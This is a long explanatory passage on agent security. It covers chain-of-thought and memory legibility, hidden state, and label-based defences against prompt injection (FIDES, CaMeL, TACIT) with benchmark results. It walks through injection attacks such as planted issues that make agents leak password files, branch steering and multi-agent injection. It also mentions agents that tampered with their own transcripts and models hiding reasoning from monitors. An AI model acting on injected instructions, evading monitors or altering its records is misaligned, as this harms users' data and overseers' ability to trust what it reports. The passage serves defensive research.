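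In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, apply the measure to complete agents, using a version they call NLS depth. An agent that reasons in text has the same depth over a whole task as in producing a single token, even if it also uses text to summarise its history, store memories or communicate with other agents. If it stores opaque memories, the longest chain of them determines the depth. If Maya's assistant read and rewrote one opaque memory on each of 250 working days, its longest hidden computation would run through about 250 passes of the model, compared with at most one if the memory were a text file.

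Sheffield and colleagues considered exempting loops that run only once a day or once a week, because they worry more about fast loops. They still counted long-term memory, because they find it alarming for a model to repeatedly store and retrieve information in ways people cannot understand.

The main change to the earlier definition is in what counts as readable. The model must first have learned to produce its output at that point by training on material people can understand, and the output must consist only of tokens that got their meaning from that training. Nobody may have since modified the model to treat those tokens as another type of data. A developer can check these conditions against the design and the training plan before training begins. The drawback is that text still counts as readable if ordinary training later makes it garbled. A low depth also doesn't mean that the builder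 can access the text. A provider could encrypt a summary written in ordinary words, and the depth would stay the same.

For a standard Transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and *S* tokens of text, the new measure is roughly:

```
NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)
```

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a limit of 32,768 tokens, so the bound on its depth is 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. That is less than half the earlier bound of 4,490, partly because Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. Because the bound depends so much on the definition, they recommend reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

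Outsiders know little about the leading commercial models. Sheffield and colleagues report that the chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much less useful to monitors than that of its predecessors. The reasons are unclear. A deeper design is one possible cause, although OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

NLS depth counts training that happens repeatedly within a task, because that can carry opaque state from one step to the next, but it leaves out training between tasks. If Maya's employer retrained her assistant every night on the day's conversations, the weights would accumulate state that nobody can read, while the NLS depth stayed the same. A builder who wants all changeable memory to be explicit therefore needs a separate rule against training between tasks.

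### Bounded and legible updates

Continual learning is when an agent keeps changing through experience after its release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats its risks as much more severe if the updates are unbounded and inscrutable than if they are bounded and legible. Unbounded updates can take the agent arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested, and inscrutable ones leave no readable text showing what has changed. Updates can be more or less bounded and legible, and weight updates tend to be less of both.

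If memory updates are bounded and legible, an operator can check a memory file for signs that the agent's goals have shifted and notice when the same idea appears in several agents. If an agent has drifted too far, the operator can clear its memory, which restores the system the developer tested as long as the model itself hasn't changed.

Storing memory as text doesn't by itself keep updates bounded, since a notes file can grow for months. According to the forum post, this growth is likely to make testing before release harder. A tester can fill a memory store with invented notes, but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that form over months of real work.

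The post also concedes that text memory can be easier to copy. An agent whose learning is all in files can copy them and start another agent with the same goals, without stealing any weights. The writers still worry more about ideas spreading through opaque memory that many agents share. A harness that handles every read of the notes can log or refuse attempts to copy them, but it can't control copies already outside its stores.

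Text may also limit what an agent can learn. A later post in the same sequence, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, predicts that agents will use both text and weights, with some memories stored more efficiently in one and some in the other. It describes a method called prompt optimization, in which a second model studies the agent's past answers and their scores, then writes better standing instructions. Anyone can read the lessons, but Biddulph and Carroll, who proposed the method, acknowledge that it performs worse than training the weights. The post suggests using it for the updates that matter most to safety and training the weights for the rest. It also cites an argument by the researcher Steven Byrnes that text alone could never be enough for work such as inventing new scientific fields. An office assistant that has to remember preferences and suppliers needs to learn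 far less.

### When readable text misleads

A readable note can still mislead. Monday's rule about finance, for example, does not show where it came from, and the model could follow it on Thursday without mentioning it in its chain of thought. The later forum post therefore separates how an agent stores a memory from how it uses one, and favors designs where the model reasons in words about each memory it retrieves.

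Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain of thought is an incomplete record. Even on a hard task, the text might contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating reasoning happens in the activations. An agent may therefore be unsafe even if a monitor finds nothing suspicious in its text.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing legibility by asking questions whose answers the tester already knows. For example, the tester might change the prompt and see whether a reader can detect the change from the chain of thought alone. They cite two studies in which models had to reason in text to succeed at a task and struggled to do so without alerting a monitor. They expect that enough fine-tuning could eventually teach a model to evade a monitor, so these results apply to the models as tested.

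Testers can also change the text and see whether the action changes, which Korbak and colleagues suggest for chains of thought. To test a stored note, the harness can repeat Thursday's call several times with the note and several times without it. If the extra address disappears when the note is removed, the note contributed to the action, whatever reasons the model gave. This test works only if the saved text is the text the model received. Sheffield and colleagues point out that agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were motivated to tamper with their own transcripts. The harness should therefore keep the record where the agent cannot change it.

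### Hidden from the user but not from the auditor

Some tasks require an agent to hide state from the person it is talking to. Maya might ask her assistant to negotiate with a supplier without revealing the highest price she would pay. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler case, hangman, in which the agent chooses a secret word and tells the player where each guessed letter occurs. Ordinary chat interfaces discard the model's reasoning after each turn, so a word chosen in that reasoning is gone by the next guess.

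An agent whose replies depend only on the public conversation provably cannot guarantee both secrecy and consistency. Suppose that in a game of Hangman the player has uncovered "_at", which fits both "cat" and "bat", and guesses C. The correct reply depends on the secret word, but the agent sees the same conversation whichever word it chose, so it has the same chance of giving each reply and cannot be reliably right for both words. The proof applies only to agents that could have chosen either word, since a program that always chose "cat" could always answer correctly.

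Baldelli and colleagues tested four open-weight models in this game and in one where the agent plays a patient with a hidden illness. They ran each combination of agent, model and game 50 times. After four turns, they copied the conversation into separate branches. They asked for the secret in one branch and asked about five possible answers in the others. The agent passed if it had not leaked the secret earlier, confirmed the answer it gave when asked for the secret, and rejected the other four. The table gives the range across the four models.

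| What the agent kept between turns | Passed, secret word | Passed, hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the public conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Notes from one of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A private block of text, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems did badly because they mostly store what has appeared in the conversation, which never includes the secret. The private block usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the space needed for all the earlier reasoning. The block worked better when the harness forced an update every turn than when the model decided whether to update. One model, Qwen3 32B, scored no more than 20% with any method on the hidden illness, and it often gave the secret away.

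Baldelli and colleagues warn that a private workspace makes an agent less transparent to both the user and the provider unless someone monitors it. But the harness inserts the workspace into the model's input as text, so it can hide the workspace from the supplier and still show every version to an auditor. They also tried having the model make small edits instead of complete rewrites, which makes each change easier to see. With either method, an auditor can use a program to compare any two saved versions.

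The encrypted reasoning that some providers return is harder to audit because the developer running the agent cannot read it. Denying the agent a private store might not solve the problem, since a model could in principle hide a secret in the wording of its replies.

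## Labelling data and following it through a run

An auditor usually reads an agent's memory after the agent has acted on it. Labels let a program intervene before the agent acts, because the program only has to check where a text came from and who may read it, not what the text means. FIDES, a Microsoft system, tracks and checks labels within a single run, from the user's request to the final answer.

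### The agent loop with labels

FIDES puts a label on every message, tool argument and stored item. Costa and colleagues extend two lines of the agent loop to carry these labels along:

```
Query(h, T):    m' = M(h, T)
                label(m') = label(h) ⊔ label(T)

Call(f, args):  stop unless the policy accepts the labels on f and args
                d', r = f(d, args)
                label(r) = label(f) ⊔ labels of args ⊔ labels of all data f read
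                all data that f wrote also gets label(r)
```

A run then repeats four steps:

1. A tool returns a result, and the harness labels it according to its source.
2. The harness adds the result to the conversation. The conversation's label becomes the join of its old label and the result's label.
3. The model reads the conversation and requests a tool call. The request and its arguments take the label of the entire conversation.
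4. The harness compares these labels with the tool's policy. If they pass, it runs the tool. If not, it refuses and tells the model, which can try something else.

The first label on any item has to come from outside the model. For an email, the builder can take the permitted readers from the sender and recipient fields, although someone may have forwarded it to others. A label can cover a whole result or a single field. Labelling fields separately helps when a mail server has authenticated the sender's address but nobody has vouched for the text. The user's message starts out trusted and public, so if Maya types a secret into her request, the harness has to give that message a stricter label.

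Costa and colleagues build their policies from two conditions: that the decision to call the tool came from trusted data, and that everyone who will receive the data may read it. In their AgentDojo tests, sending money required the first condition, adding people to a calendar event required both, and sending an email required at least one. The email rule assumes that when nothing in the conversation is untrusted, a user who asks to send data to someone not on the list of permitted readers intends to do so. But the rule also allows a model working only from trusted data to pick the wrong recipient by mistake and send data to someone who shouldn't have it.

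### Two emails and a reply

Microsoft's June 2026 post *Information-flow control* works through an example with no attacker. A user named Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in his inbox. One, from his colleague Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't yet allowed to see them.

| Step | Who may read the new text | Who may read the whole conversation |
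|---|---|---|
| Alex makes his request | Anyone | Anyone |
| The agent reads Priya's mail | Alex, Priya | Alex, Priya |
| The agent reads Marco's mail | Alex, Marco | Alex |
| The model writes a reply to Marco | Alex | Alex |

The reply's label is the intersection of the labels on everything the model read: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. Marco isn't in that set, so the harness must ask Alex before sending him the reply. If Priya had copied Marco in on her mail, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could answer him without asking.

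The harness would also have to request approval before the agent replied to Priya, who isn't on the final list either. The reply to Marco would need approval even if it said only that Alex was away on Friday, because the label depends on what the model read, not on what it wrote.

The outcome also depends on the integrity labels. Microsoft published a sample policy for a tool that posts to Teams channels. The policy allows any message if the conversation is trusted. If it isn't, the policy allows the message only if every member of the channel may read it. Otherwise, the user sees who would gain access and decides whether to send it. If the mail tool followed the same policy and the harness counted colleagues' mail as trusted, the first rule would allow the sales figures to go to Marco.

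### How one untrusted message restricts the rest of the run

The conversation's label can only rise, because messages are added and never removed. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) traces the effect on an agent that sorts problem reports, called issues, for a software project. The agent can read issues and files, write files and post public comments. An attacker opens an issue that looks like an ordinary bug report but ends with an instruction to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment.

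The harness blocks this attack even if the model doesn't detect it and follows the attacker's instructions. When the model reads the issue, the conversation becomes untrusted but stays public. The harness then lets the model read the password file, whose contents are trusted but private, so the conversation becomes private too. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the harness blocks the comment. If the attacker had asked for a change to a file instead, the harness would have blocked that because the file-writing tool doesn't accept untrusted conversations.

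The agent has its file-writing tool so that it can correct obvious typos, but it now needs approval to do so, even when an honest user reported the typo. Microsoft says the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the issue from the conversation.

Kolluri and colleagues describe a harmless but untrusted email that lists ten tasks, each needing a tool that requires a trusted decision. Once an agent has read the email, the user has to approve ten separate calls, which is tedious. Before opening the email, the researchers' agent, Prudentia, can instead ask the user to endorse it, which takes one approval. The user then vouches for everything in the email, including anything hidden in it.

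### Passing data without reading it

FIDES avoids most of this by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation. When a tool returns an item whose label would raise the conversation's label, the harness stores the item in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call, and the harness inserts the contents just before the tool runs. Because the model never reads the contents, the conversation keeps its label.

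This solves the problem with Maya's payment summary, where a single label for the whole conversation would block the manager's copy along with the stranger's. Suppose the harness has kept the untrusted label on Monday's note. On Thursday, the planning model sees a name such as `#note_0` and learns nothing about the supposed rule from finance. It takes the recipient from Maya's request, so that choice is trusted. The summary comes from mail and may be untrusted, but it is in another variable, and the model passes it along by name:

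```
send_message(to=manager, text=#summary_0)
```

A policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting untrusted text. Under such a policy, an agent can send a manager a summary of mail he is allowed to read, but it can't send anything to a stranger.

FIDES hides an item only when it has to, so the model still sees fields with acceptable labels, such as the dates and amounts of bank transactions. The model may then guess from those fields instead of reading the hidden ones. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked for a new password if any transaction looked suspicious. The transaction descriptions were hidden in variables, which the model never opened. It judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was high, and changed the password. This broke no policy, because no untrusted data had influenced the decision.

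*APPA* (2026) contains the restriction differently, by opening an isolated branch of the conversation when needed. It doesn't undo anything the branch has already done outside the conversation.

### The quarantined model

Passing variables is enough to forward an email, but summarizing one requires a model to read the text. FIDES gives this job to a quarantined model, which has no tools and receives only a question and the contents of the chosen variables. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this idea in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern. If the email contains an instruction to send a file somewhere, the quarantined model can at worst repeat the instruction as text. Its answer goes into a new variable that carries the label of everything it read.

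The planning model can also fix the format of the answer, for instance to yes or no. The software that runs the quarantined model enforces this through constrained decoding, which at each step allows only tokens that fit the format. Costa and colleagues show how far each technique goes with three requests, adapted here to Maya:

| Maya's request | What the agent does | What the planning model learns from the mail |
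|---|---|---|
| Send my top three emails to my manager | Reads the emails into a variable and passes it to the message tool | Nothing |
| Summarize them and send him the summary | Has the quarantined model write the summary into a second variable and passes that on | Nothing |
| If one of them asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar | Asks the quarantined model whether there is a request and looks at the answer. If there is one, has it extract the details and passes them to the calendar tool | One yes or no |

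Costa and colleagues call the first two requests data-independent, because one fixed sequence of tool calls works whatever the emails contain. The third is data-dependent, because the planning model needs information from the emails before it can choose the next step. If a yes-or-no answer isn't enough, the model can open a variable and read the full text, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

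*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a quarantined agent that may send the planning agent only values of restricted types, such as whole numbers and true-or-false answers. It may not send free text because, unlike a true-or-false answer, free text can contain a command.

The quarantined model is still easy to manipulate. A stranger's email could cause it to return an empty summary or praise a particular hotel, and FIDES would deliver the result. That result carries an untrusted label, so the harness could warn the reader or withhold the text.

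A tool call's arguments need as much care as the decision to make the call. In the third request, the stranger's email supplies the list of people to invite. Costa and colleagues' rule for consequential tools in AgentDojo checked the decision to call the tool but ignored the labels on its arguments. Under that rule, if Maya told her assistant to pay an invoice, the assistant could take the account number from a stranger's email. A payment tool in real use also needs a rule for the account number.

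Costa and colleagues counted by hand how many AgentDojo attacks actually succeeded with GPT-4o as the model. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES, which sometimes looked inside variables and then carried on as normal. None succeeded against a planner that could pass variables but never look inside them, although the paper says every planner allowed practical attacks without policy checks. With checks on, none succeeded against any of the three. These tests didn't use constrained decoding, and FIDES created variables only for untrusted data, not for secret data, so they don't show how well restricted answers work.

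### Counting bits

A yes-or-no answer drawn from a stranger's email is still untrusted, so a simple integrity rule would block every action that follows it. Costa and colleagues add the answer's type to its label. The types form an ordering by how much information they can carry:

```
yes/no  ⊑  choice from a fixed list  ⊑  free text
```

An untrusted yes or no then has a different label from an untrusted paragraph. A policy can let an action such as adding a meeting depend on the yes or no but not on the paragraph, because a yes or no gives the stranger at most 1 bit of influence over what happens. Likewise, a yes or no drawn from a confidential document reveals at most 1 bit of it.

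The limit holds only for a single answer. Twenty yes-or-no answers can carry 20 bits, which is enough to distinguish 1,048,576 possibilities and so to reveal any six-digit code. The labels don't show this, because joining two labels of the same type gives that type again. A decision that depends on twenty answers therefore has the same label as a decision that depends on one.

The harness therefore has to keep a separate count over the whole run. If question *i* has *kᵢ* possible outcomes, the answers to *n* questions can form at most *k₁* × *k₂* × … × *kₙ* different sequences, and a budget of *B* bits requires:

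```
log₂ k₁ + log₂ k₂ + … + log₂ kₙ  ≤  B
```

A choice among three tasks uses about 1.6 bits, as does a yes-or-no question that can also fail with an error, because the failure is a third outcome. FIDES as published has no bit budget, but Costa and colleagues note that the loop could keep the labeled history of a run and check any rule over it. A budget is one such rule. When the budget runs out, the harness can ask Maya or treat further answers like free text. The planning model can also use fewer bits by asking better questions. For example, asking whether any of twenty emails requests a meeting uses 1 bit, while asking about each email separately uses 20.

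*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a working ledger of this kind for a system in which a cloud model helps to answer questions about private documents. The ledger counts each answer against a budget in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. In one test, the researchers planted a secret code and asked 48 questions designed to extract it. The system revealed the code 46 times without a budget, while one version with a budget of 4 or 16 nats never did. The 16-nat budget could not mathematically guarantee secrecy, because revealing a code with a million possible values takes only 13.8 nats. The result at that level therefore applies only to the questions tested, and a cleverer attack might succeed.

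A budget also counts all bits equally. If an email can change the answer to "Has the supplier confirmed its new bank details?" to yes, that single bit may redirect every future payment. The policy has to depend on what each answer decides as well as the number of answers so far.

### Fixing the program first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses the same division between two models but plans earlier. The planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and it writes a complete program before any tool runs. For one of Maya's requests, the program might look like this:

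```
mails   = read_mail(sender="supplier")
overdue = ask_quarantined("Is any payment overdue?", mails, yes_or_no)
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarize the payments.", mails, text)
if overdue:
    send_message(to=manager, text=summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores each value with two records. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the value's sources and its permitted readers. CaMeL calls the records "capabilities", but they work as labels because they describe a value and don't grant the power to do anything. Before each tool call, a policy written as an ordinary Python function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

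*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls have to follow a program that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. A hostile email can change the value of `overdue`, and so determine whether the message is sent, but it can't add a second message.

| | FIDES | CaMeL |
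|---|---|---|
| When does the model choose the actions? | One at a time, as results come in | All at once, before any tool runs |
| Can the planning model read untrusted text? | Yes, by opening a variable, which restricts its later actions | No |
| How can untrusted text affect the sequence of actions? | Through answers and variables that the planning model looks at | By deciding which branches of the program run |
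| What if the email itself contains the list of tasks? | The model can read the list, but consequential steps then need approval | The program can contain only steps the model foresaw |

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies the last row as a basic limit of designs that fix the plan first. It also describes branch steering, an attack in which someone alters what the agent observes so that the program takes a valid branch that serves the attacker. For example, a shopping agent might have one branch for buying an item that is in stock and another for buying a substitute, and an attacker could alter a web page to control which branch the agent takes.

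A fixed program doesn't protect the arguments it passes to tools. Nikolaou and colleagues show a plan that finds Bob's email address in a channel's messages and then sends a message to that address. Anyone who can post in the channel can supply a different address without changing the program. The message tool's policy therefore has to reject recipients that came from an untrusted source.

FIDES and CaMeL both trust the descriptions of their tools. According to *SPA*, a system called ACE removes part of the risk this creates. Its planning model defines abstract tools from the user's request alone, and a later step matches them to the installed tools, so a malicious tool description cannot directly influence the plan.

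The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent queried the database, the second coordinated the work and the third sent messages. An instruction hidden in the database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data, as intended. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. The messaging agent's planning model then added an email to the attacker.

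The proposed remedy is to give agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that keeps its labels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and in none with the two channels. Maya's assistant needs the same separation if it sends requests to Priya's assistant.

### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the datastore, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that look the same to an outside observer but contain different secrets. Run the agent on *d*₁ and write down the tool calls it makes. Then make the same calls on *d*₂. The observer must see the same result both times:

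```
if d₁ =L d₂, then g(d₁) =L g(d₂)
```

Here =L means "equal in everything public", and *g* is the combined effect on the datastore of the calls the agent made from *d*₁.

For example, Maya might ask her assistant to check her private mail and, if she has a medical appointment on Friday, mark her as away in a public calendar. If the assistant copied the clinic's name into the calendar, the entry would contain a secret, which explicit secrecy is meant to prevent. If it wrote only "Away on Friday", the entry would satisfy explicit secrecy, because the same calls would produce the same entry whatever the mail contained. A colleague who knows what Maya asked for can still infer from the entry's existence that she has an appointment. A strict policy might block the entry because the decision to write it depended on private mail, but explicit secrecy doesn't require that.

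The formal definition is narrower than this description because it treats the arguments of each call as fixed values. If the model reads the clinic's name in one call and types it into the next, the definition counts the name as part of the second call, not as a secret that moved. Maya then relies on the policy check on the argument's label for protection.

Non-interference is the stronger property. It requires that the observer see no difference between a complete run from *d*₁ and one from *d*₂, even if the agent chooses different calls in each. The calendar entry would violate this requirement because it appears in only one run.

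Costa and colleagues judged this guarantee unusable. Maya's assistant opens her mailbox for almost every task. Under the guarantee, it could not then answer an outside email, even to say thank you, because whether it answers might depend on a secret. It also could not search the public web, because the search would show up in a website's visitor statistics. *PACE* (2026), a defence that checks agents' tool calls, uses a probabilistic form of non-interference as a standard for comparison but doesn't claim to provide it.

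A similar property is more practical for integrity. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes agents in a small formal language, states that changing untrusted data cannot change any value that tests as trusted. Untrusted data can still affect other values, but those fail the test, so a policy can keep them out of important arguments.

Costa and colleagues also exclude timing and the length of network messages from their model. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point to similar leaks in CaMeL. A program that fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number reveals the number to whoever reads the site's log. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals 1 bit per run.

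None of these guarantees helps if a label is wrong. If a tool marks a stranger's text as trusted, every later check will pass it.

### The prototypes Microsoft has released

By June 2026, Microsoft and GitHub had added labels to three products, all as experimental or optional features. Two of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to outside tools. MCP lets a tool attach extra data to its results, and this data can include the label without affecting software that doesn't use it.

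| Product | What the feature does | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server | Labels its results as public or private and as trusted or untrusted | One label for each whole result |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line | Keeps a label for the conversation and checks it before selected GitHub tools run | Doesn't cover all tools, or any other MCP server |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents | Tracks labels, checks policies, stores untrusted text in variables and provides a quarantined model | Available only in Python, and the quarantined model can answer only one question at a time, with no follow-up |

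Together, the first two address an attack that researchers demonstrated about a year earlier. A stranger opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one. An agent with access to both reads the issue, fetches the private data and posts it as a public comment. By the time the agent tries to comment, the conversation is labelled untrusted and private, and Microsoft's policy forbids public posts from such a conversation. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish without interruption.

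The GitHub server labels anything from a public repository as public and untrusted, and anything from a private repository as private and trusted. If an employee pasted a customer's email into a private issue, the server would wrongly label the email as trusted.

Servers whose tools don't support labels need more work. Microsoft has released a gateway that sits between an agent and such tools. For each tool, the developer has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and write a policy or choose a ready-made one. Microsoft had done this for selected tools in its own office suite.

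User approval in the Agent Framework is still crude. Developers can have the framework ask the user to approve a call that violates a policy, but the request shows only the tool's name and the label that caused the violation. It doesn't show how the conversation got that label.

A developer should also check how the framework treats results from unlabeled tools. According to Microsoft's May 2026 announcement, it treats them as trusted and public, so if a developer forgot to label a mail tool, every stranger's email would count as trusted. Microsoft's documentation lists the default as untrusted and public, which is safer against injected instructions but still lets secrets from unlabeled tools go anywhere. The developer can set the trust and confidentiality defaults explicitly, then test them in a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking calls.

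## Checking data flows before the agent's code runs

FIDES and CaMeL check labels while the agent is running, so they catch a forbidden step only when the agent reaches it. Alternatively, the agent can write its next actions as a short program, which is checked in full before any of it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system built at the Swiss university EPFL that works this way. The agent writes code in the programming language Scala 3, and the compiler rejects any code that could use a file, network connection or other resource its type does not declare.

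TACIT is an MCP server, so existing agents can connect to it without changes. Each action goes through four steps:

1. The agent sends a snippet of Scala code as the argument of a tool call.
2. The compiler checks the snippet in "safe mode", a restricted form of the language.
3. If the check fails, none of the snippet runs. The agent receives the error messages and can try again.
4. If the check succeeds, TACIT runs the snippet and returns the output to the agent.

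The snippet can reach files, commands and the network only through TACIT's library. An agent with its own file or shell tools could bypass the check, so lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's code repository, advises users to switch those tools off.

### Capture sets and pure functions

A capability is a program value that code must hold to perform an effect. If `f` is a capability for a file, code without a reference to `f` cannot write to that file. Scala's capture checking adds a record, in the type of each value, of the capabilities that the value may use. This record is the capture set:

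```
T^{x₁, …, xₙ}    a value of type T that may use the capabilities x₁ to xₙ
T                a value of type T that can use no capabilities
```

The capture set is an upper bound. It includes every capability the code could use on any path, even if a particular run never takes that path.

A function that writes its input to `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means it returns nothing useful. A function that only counts the characters in a text has the type `String -> Int`. Its capture set is empty, so it is a pure function, which can compute a result but cannot write a file, send a message or print anything. Odersky and colleagues use the term local purity for the ability to require purity of one part of a program while the rest can still have effects.

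### An accepted and a rejected operation

The builder chooses which files are sensitive, and TACIT wraps their contents in a container type called `Classified`. The agent can work on the contents only by passing a function to the container's `map` method:

```
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The plain arrow in `T -> U` means that the function must be pure. Its result comes back in a new `Classified` container. Suppose that Maya's assistant has access to a confidential contract and an ordinary notes file:

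```
val contract = readClassified("secret/contract.txt")
val notes    = access("notes.txt")

contract.map(text => text.length)          // accepted
contract.map(text => notes.write(text))    // rejected
```

The first function has the type `String -> Int`, which the compiler accepts. The second has the type `String ->{notes} Unit`, which the compiler rejects because the capability `notes` cannot flow into an empty capture set. It would also reject a function that prints the contract, because printing needs a capability too. In tests by Odersky and colleagues, agents tried both kinds of leak and the compiler blocked them.

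A sandbox, which limits the files and addresses a program can reach, would probably miss this leak. The agent is allowed to read the contract and to call the cloud model it runs on, and the leak occurs when data from the contract flows into that call.

The assistant may still need to summarize the contract. TACIT's `chat` function sends classified text to a second model and returns the answer in a `Classified` container. This second model is trusted with secrets, unlike the cloud model that writes the code, and does the same job as the quarantined model in FIDES.

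Local purity also blocks some implicit flows that FIDES allows. If Maya's mail is classified, the function that reads it cannot hold the calendar capability, so it cannot add even a neutral entry such as "Away on Friday". Odersky and colleagues say this guarantees non-interference, the property that Costa and colleagues judged unusable for a whole agent. TACIT applies it only to classified data, so the assistant stays useful as long as most of its tasks don't require acting on the contents of that data.

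### Why a file capability cannot outlive its block

An agent gets access to files by calling `requestFileSystem` with a directory and a block, which is a section of code that runs with that access. The access ends when the block finishes. An agent might try to keep it by returning a function for later use:

```
val readLater = requestFileSystem("/home/maya/work") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("plan.txt").read()
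}
readLater()    // would use fs after the block has ended
```

The inner function has the type `() ->{fs} String`. The capability `fs` exists only inside the block, so the type of the block's result cannot include it, and the compiler rejects the code. Putting the function in a list or assigning it to an outside variable fails for the same reason. A file handle captures `fs` as well, so it cannot leave the block either.

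The compiler would accept the block if it read the file immediately and returned the text, because text holds no capability. The agent therefore keeps any text it has already read, even after its access to the file ends.

A function that handles secrets cannot open a block of its own, because calling `requestFileSystem` requires an additional capability for input and output, which a pure function does not have.

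### What persists from one turn to the next

TACIT can run each snippet in a fresh environment or in a session that keeps definitions between calls. In a session, Maya might first ask for a summary of the contract and then ask how long it is:

```
// First turn
val summary = requestFileSystem("/home/maya/work") {
  val doc = readClassified("secret/contract.txt")
  chat("Summarize:", doc)
}
println(summary)

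// Second turn
val length = summary.map(_.length)
println(length)
```

The variable `summary` is still there in the second turn, but the file capability is not. The summary could leave the block because it is a classified value, not a capability. Both print commands send Maya the real content through a separate output channel. The agent receives only `Classified(****)`, so neither the summary nor its length enters the conversation sent to the cloud model.

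| What the first turn created | In the second turn |
|---|---|
| File capability | Expired when its block ended |
| Ordinary text or number | Available, and also in the conversation if the agent printed it |
| Function definition | Available, and the agent can replace it |
| Classified value | Available, but still wrapped |

The session also stores state, so it belongs in the builder's inventory. That state is explicit, but the wrapper records only that a value is secret, not which file it came from or who may read it. The server can log every execution to disk, so a reviewer can use the logged code to reconstruct where a value came from.

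Odersky and colleagues argue that CaMeL loses track of a value once it enters a model's conversation as ordinary language. TACIT avoids this by keeping classified text out of the main model's conversation.

Redaction makes mistakes harder for the agent to notice. In one set of tests, the agent's instructions included a warning that an error inside a `map` function would be hidden, because an error message could reveal part of the secret. The code would appear to have worked, but the user would see nothing. The agent therefore had to return a readable message such as "No matching file found" as the classified result.

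### What the experiments measured

To test for leaks, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secret keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, a malicious user asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them. They ran all 131 trials on each of two models, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them in plain text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

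| Model | Measure | Secrets wrapped | Secrets as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Secure trials | 100% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ordinary tasks completed | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Secure trials | 100% | 91.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Ordinary tasks completed | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, Claude leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11, so the wrapper made a visible difference in only 13 cases. The compiler's rule is better evidence than the perfect score because it applies to every snippet, not just the attacks in the test.

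Claude completed fewer tasks without the wrapper partly because it often ran out of time or turns. It also sometimes stopped to warn the user when it noticed an injection.

The researchers then tested whether writing Scala makes agents worse at their work. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer, they ran each task 10 times with three models. All three did better with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. The gains ranged from 0.8 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 on airline tasks to 3.7 for gpt-oss-120b on retail tasks. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to the typed results and the compiler's error messages.

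On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of about five problems. On τ²-bench, the agents rarely had trouble with the compiler. Depending on the model and domain, between 0.32% and 7.93% of snippets needed a retry, and those needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. Compiling usually took less than a second.

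These results show how writing typed code affects performance, but not how working with hidden data does, because the customer records in τ²-bench were not classified. AgentDojo is a better test of that second effect because its tools, as adapted for TACIT, return mail, files and chat messages as classified values. With the model o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of office tasks and 47.6% of chat tasks, compared with 81.4% and 68.6% for CaMeL. These gaps are large, although Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' results comparable. TACIT did better than CaMeL elsewhere, including on travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it completed 64.3% and CaMeL 1.4%.

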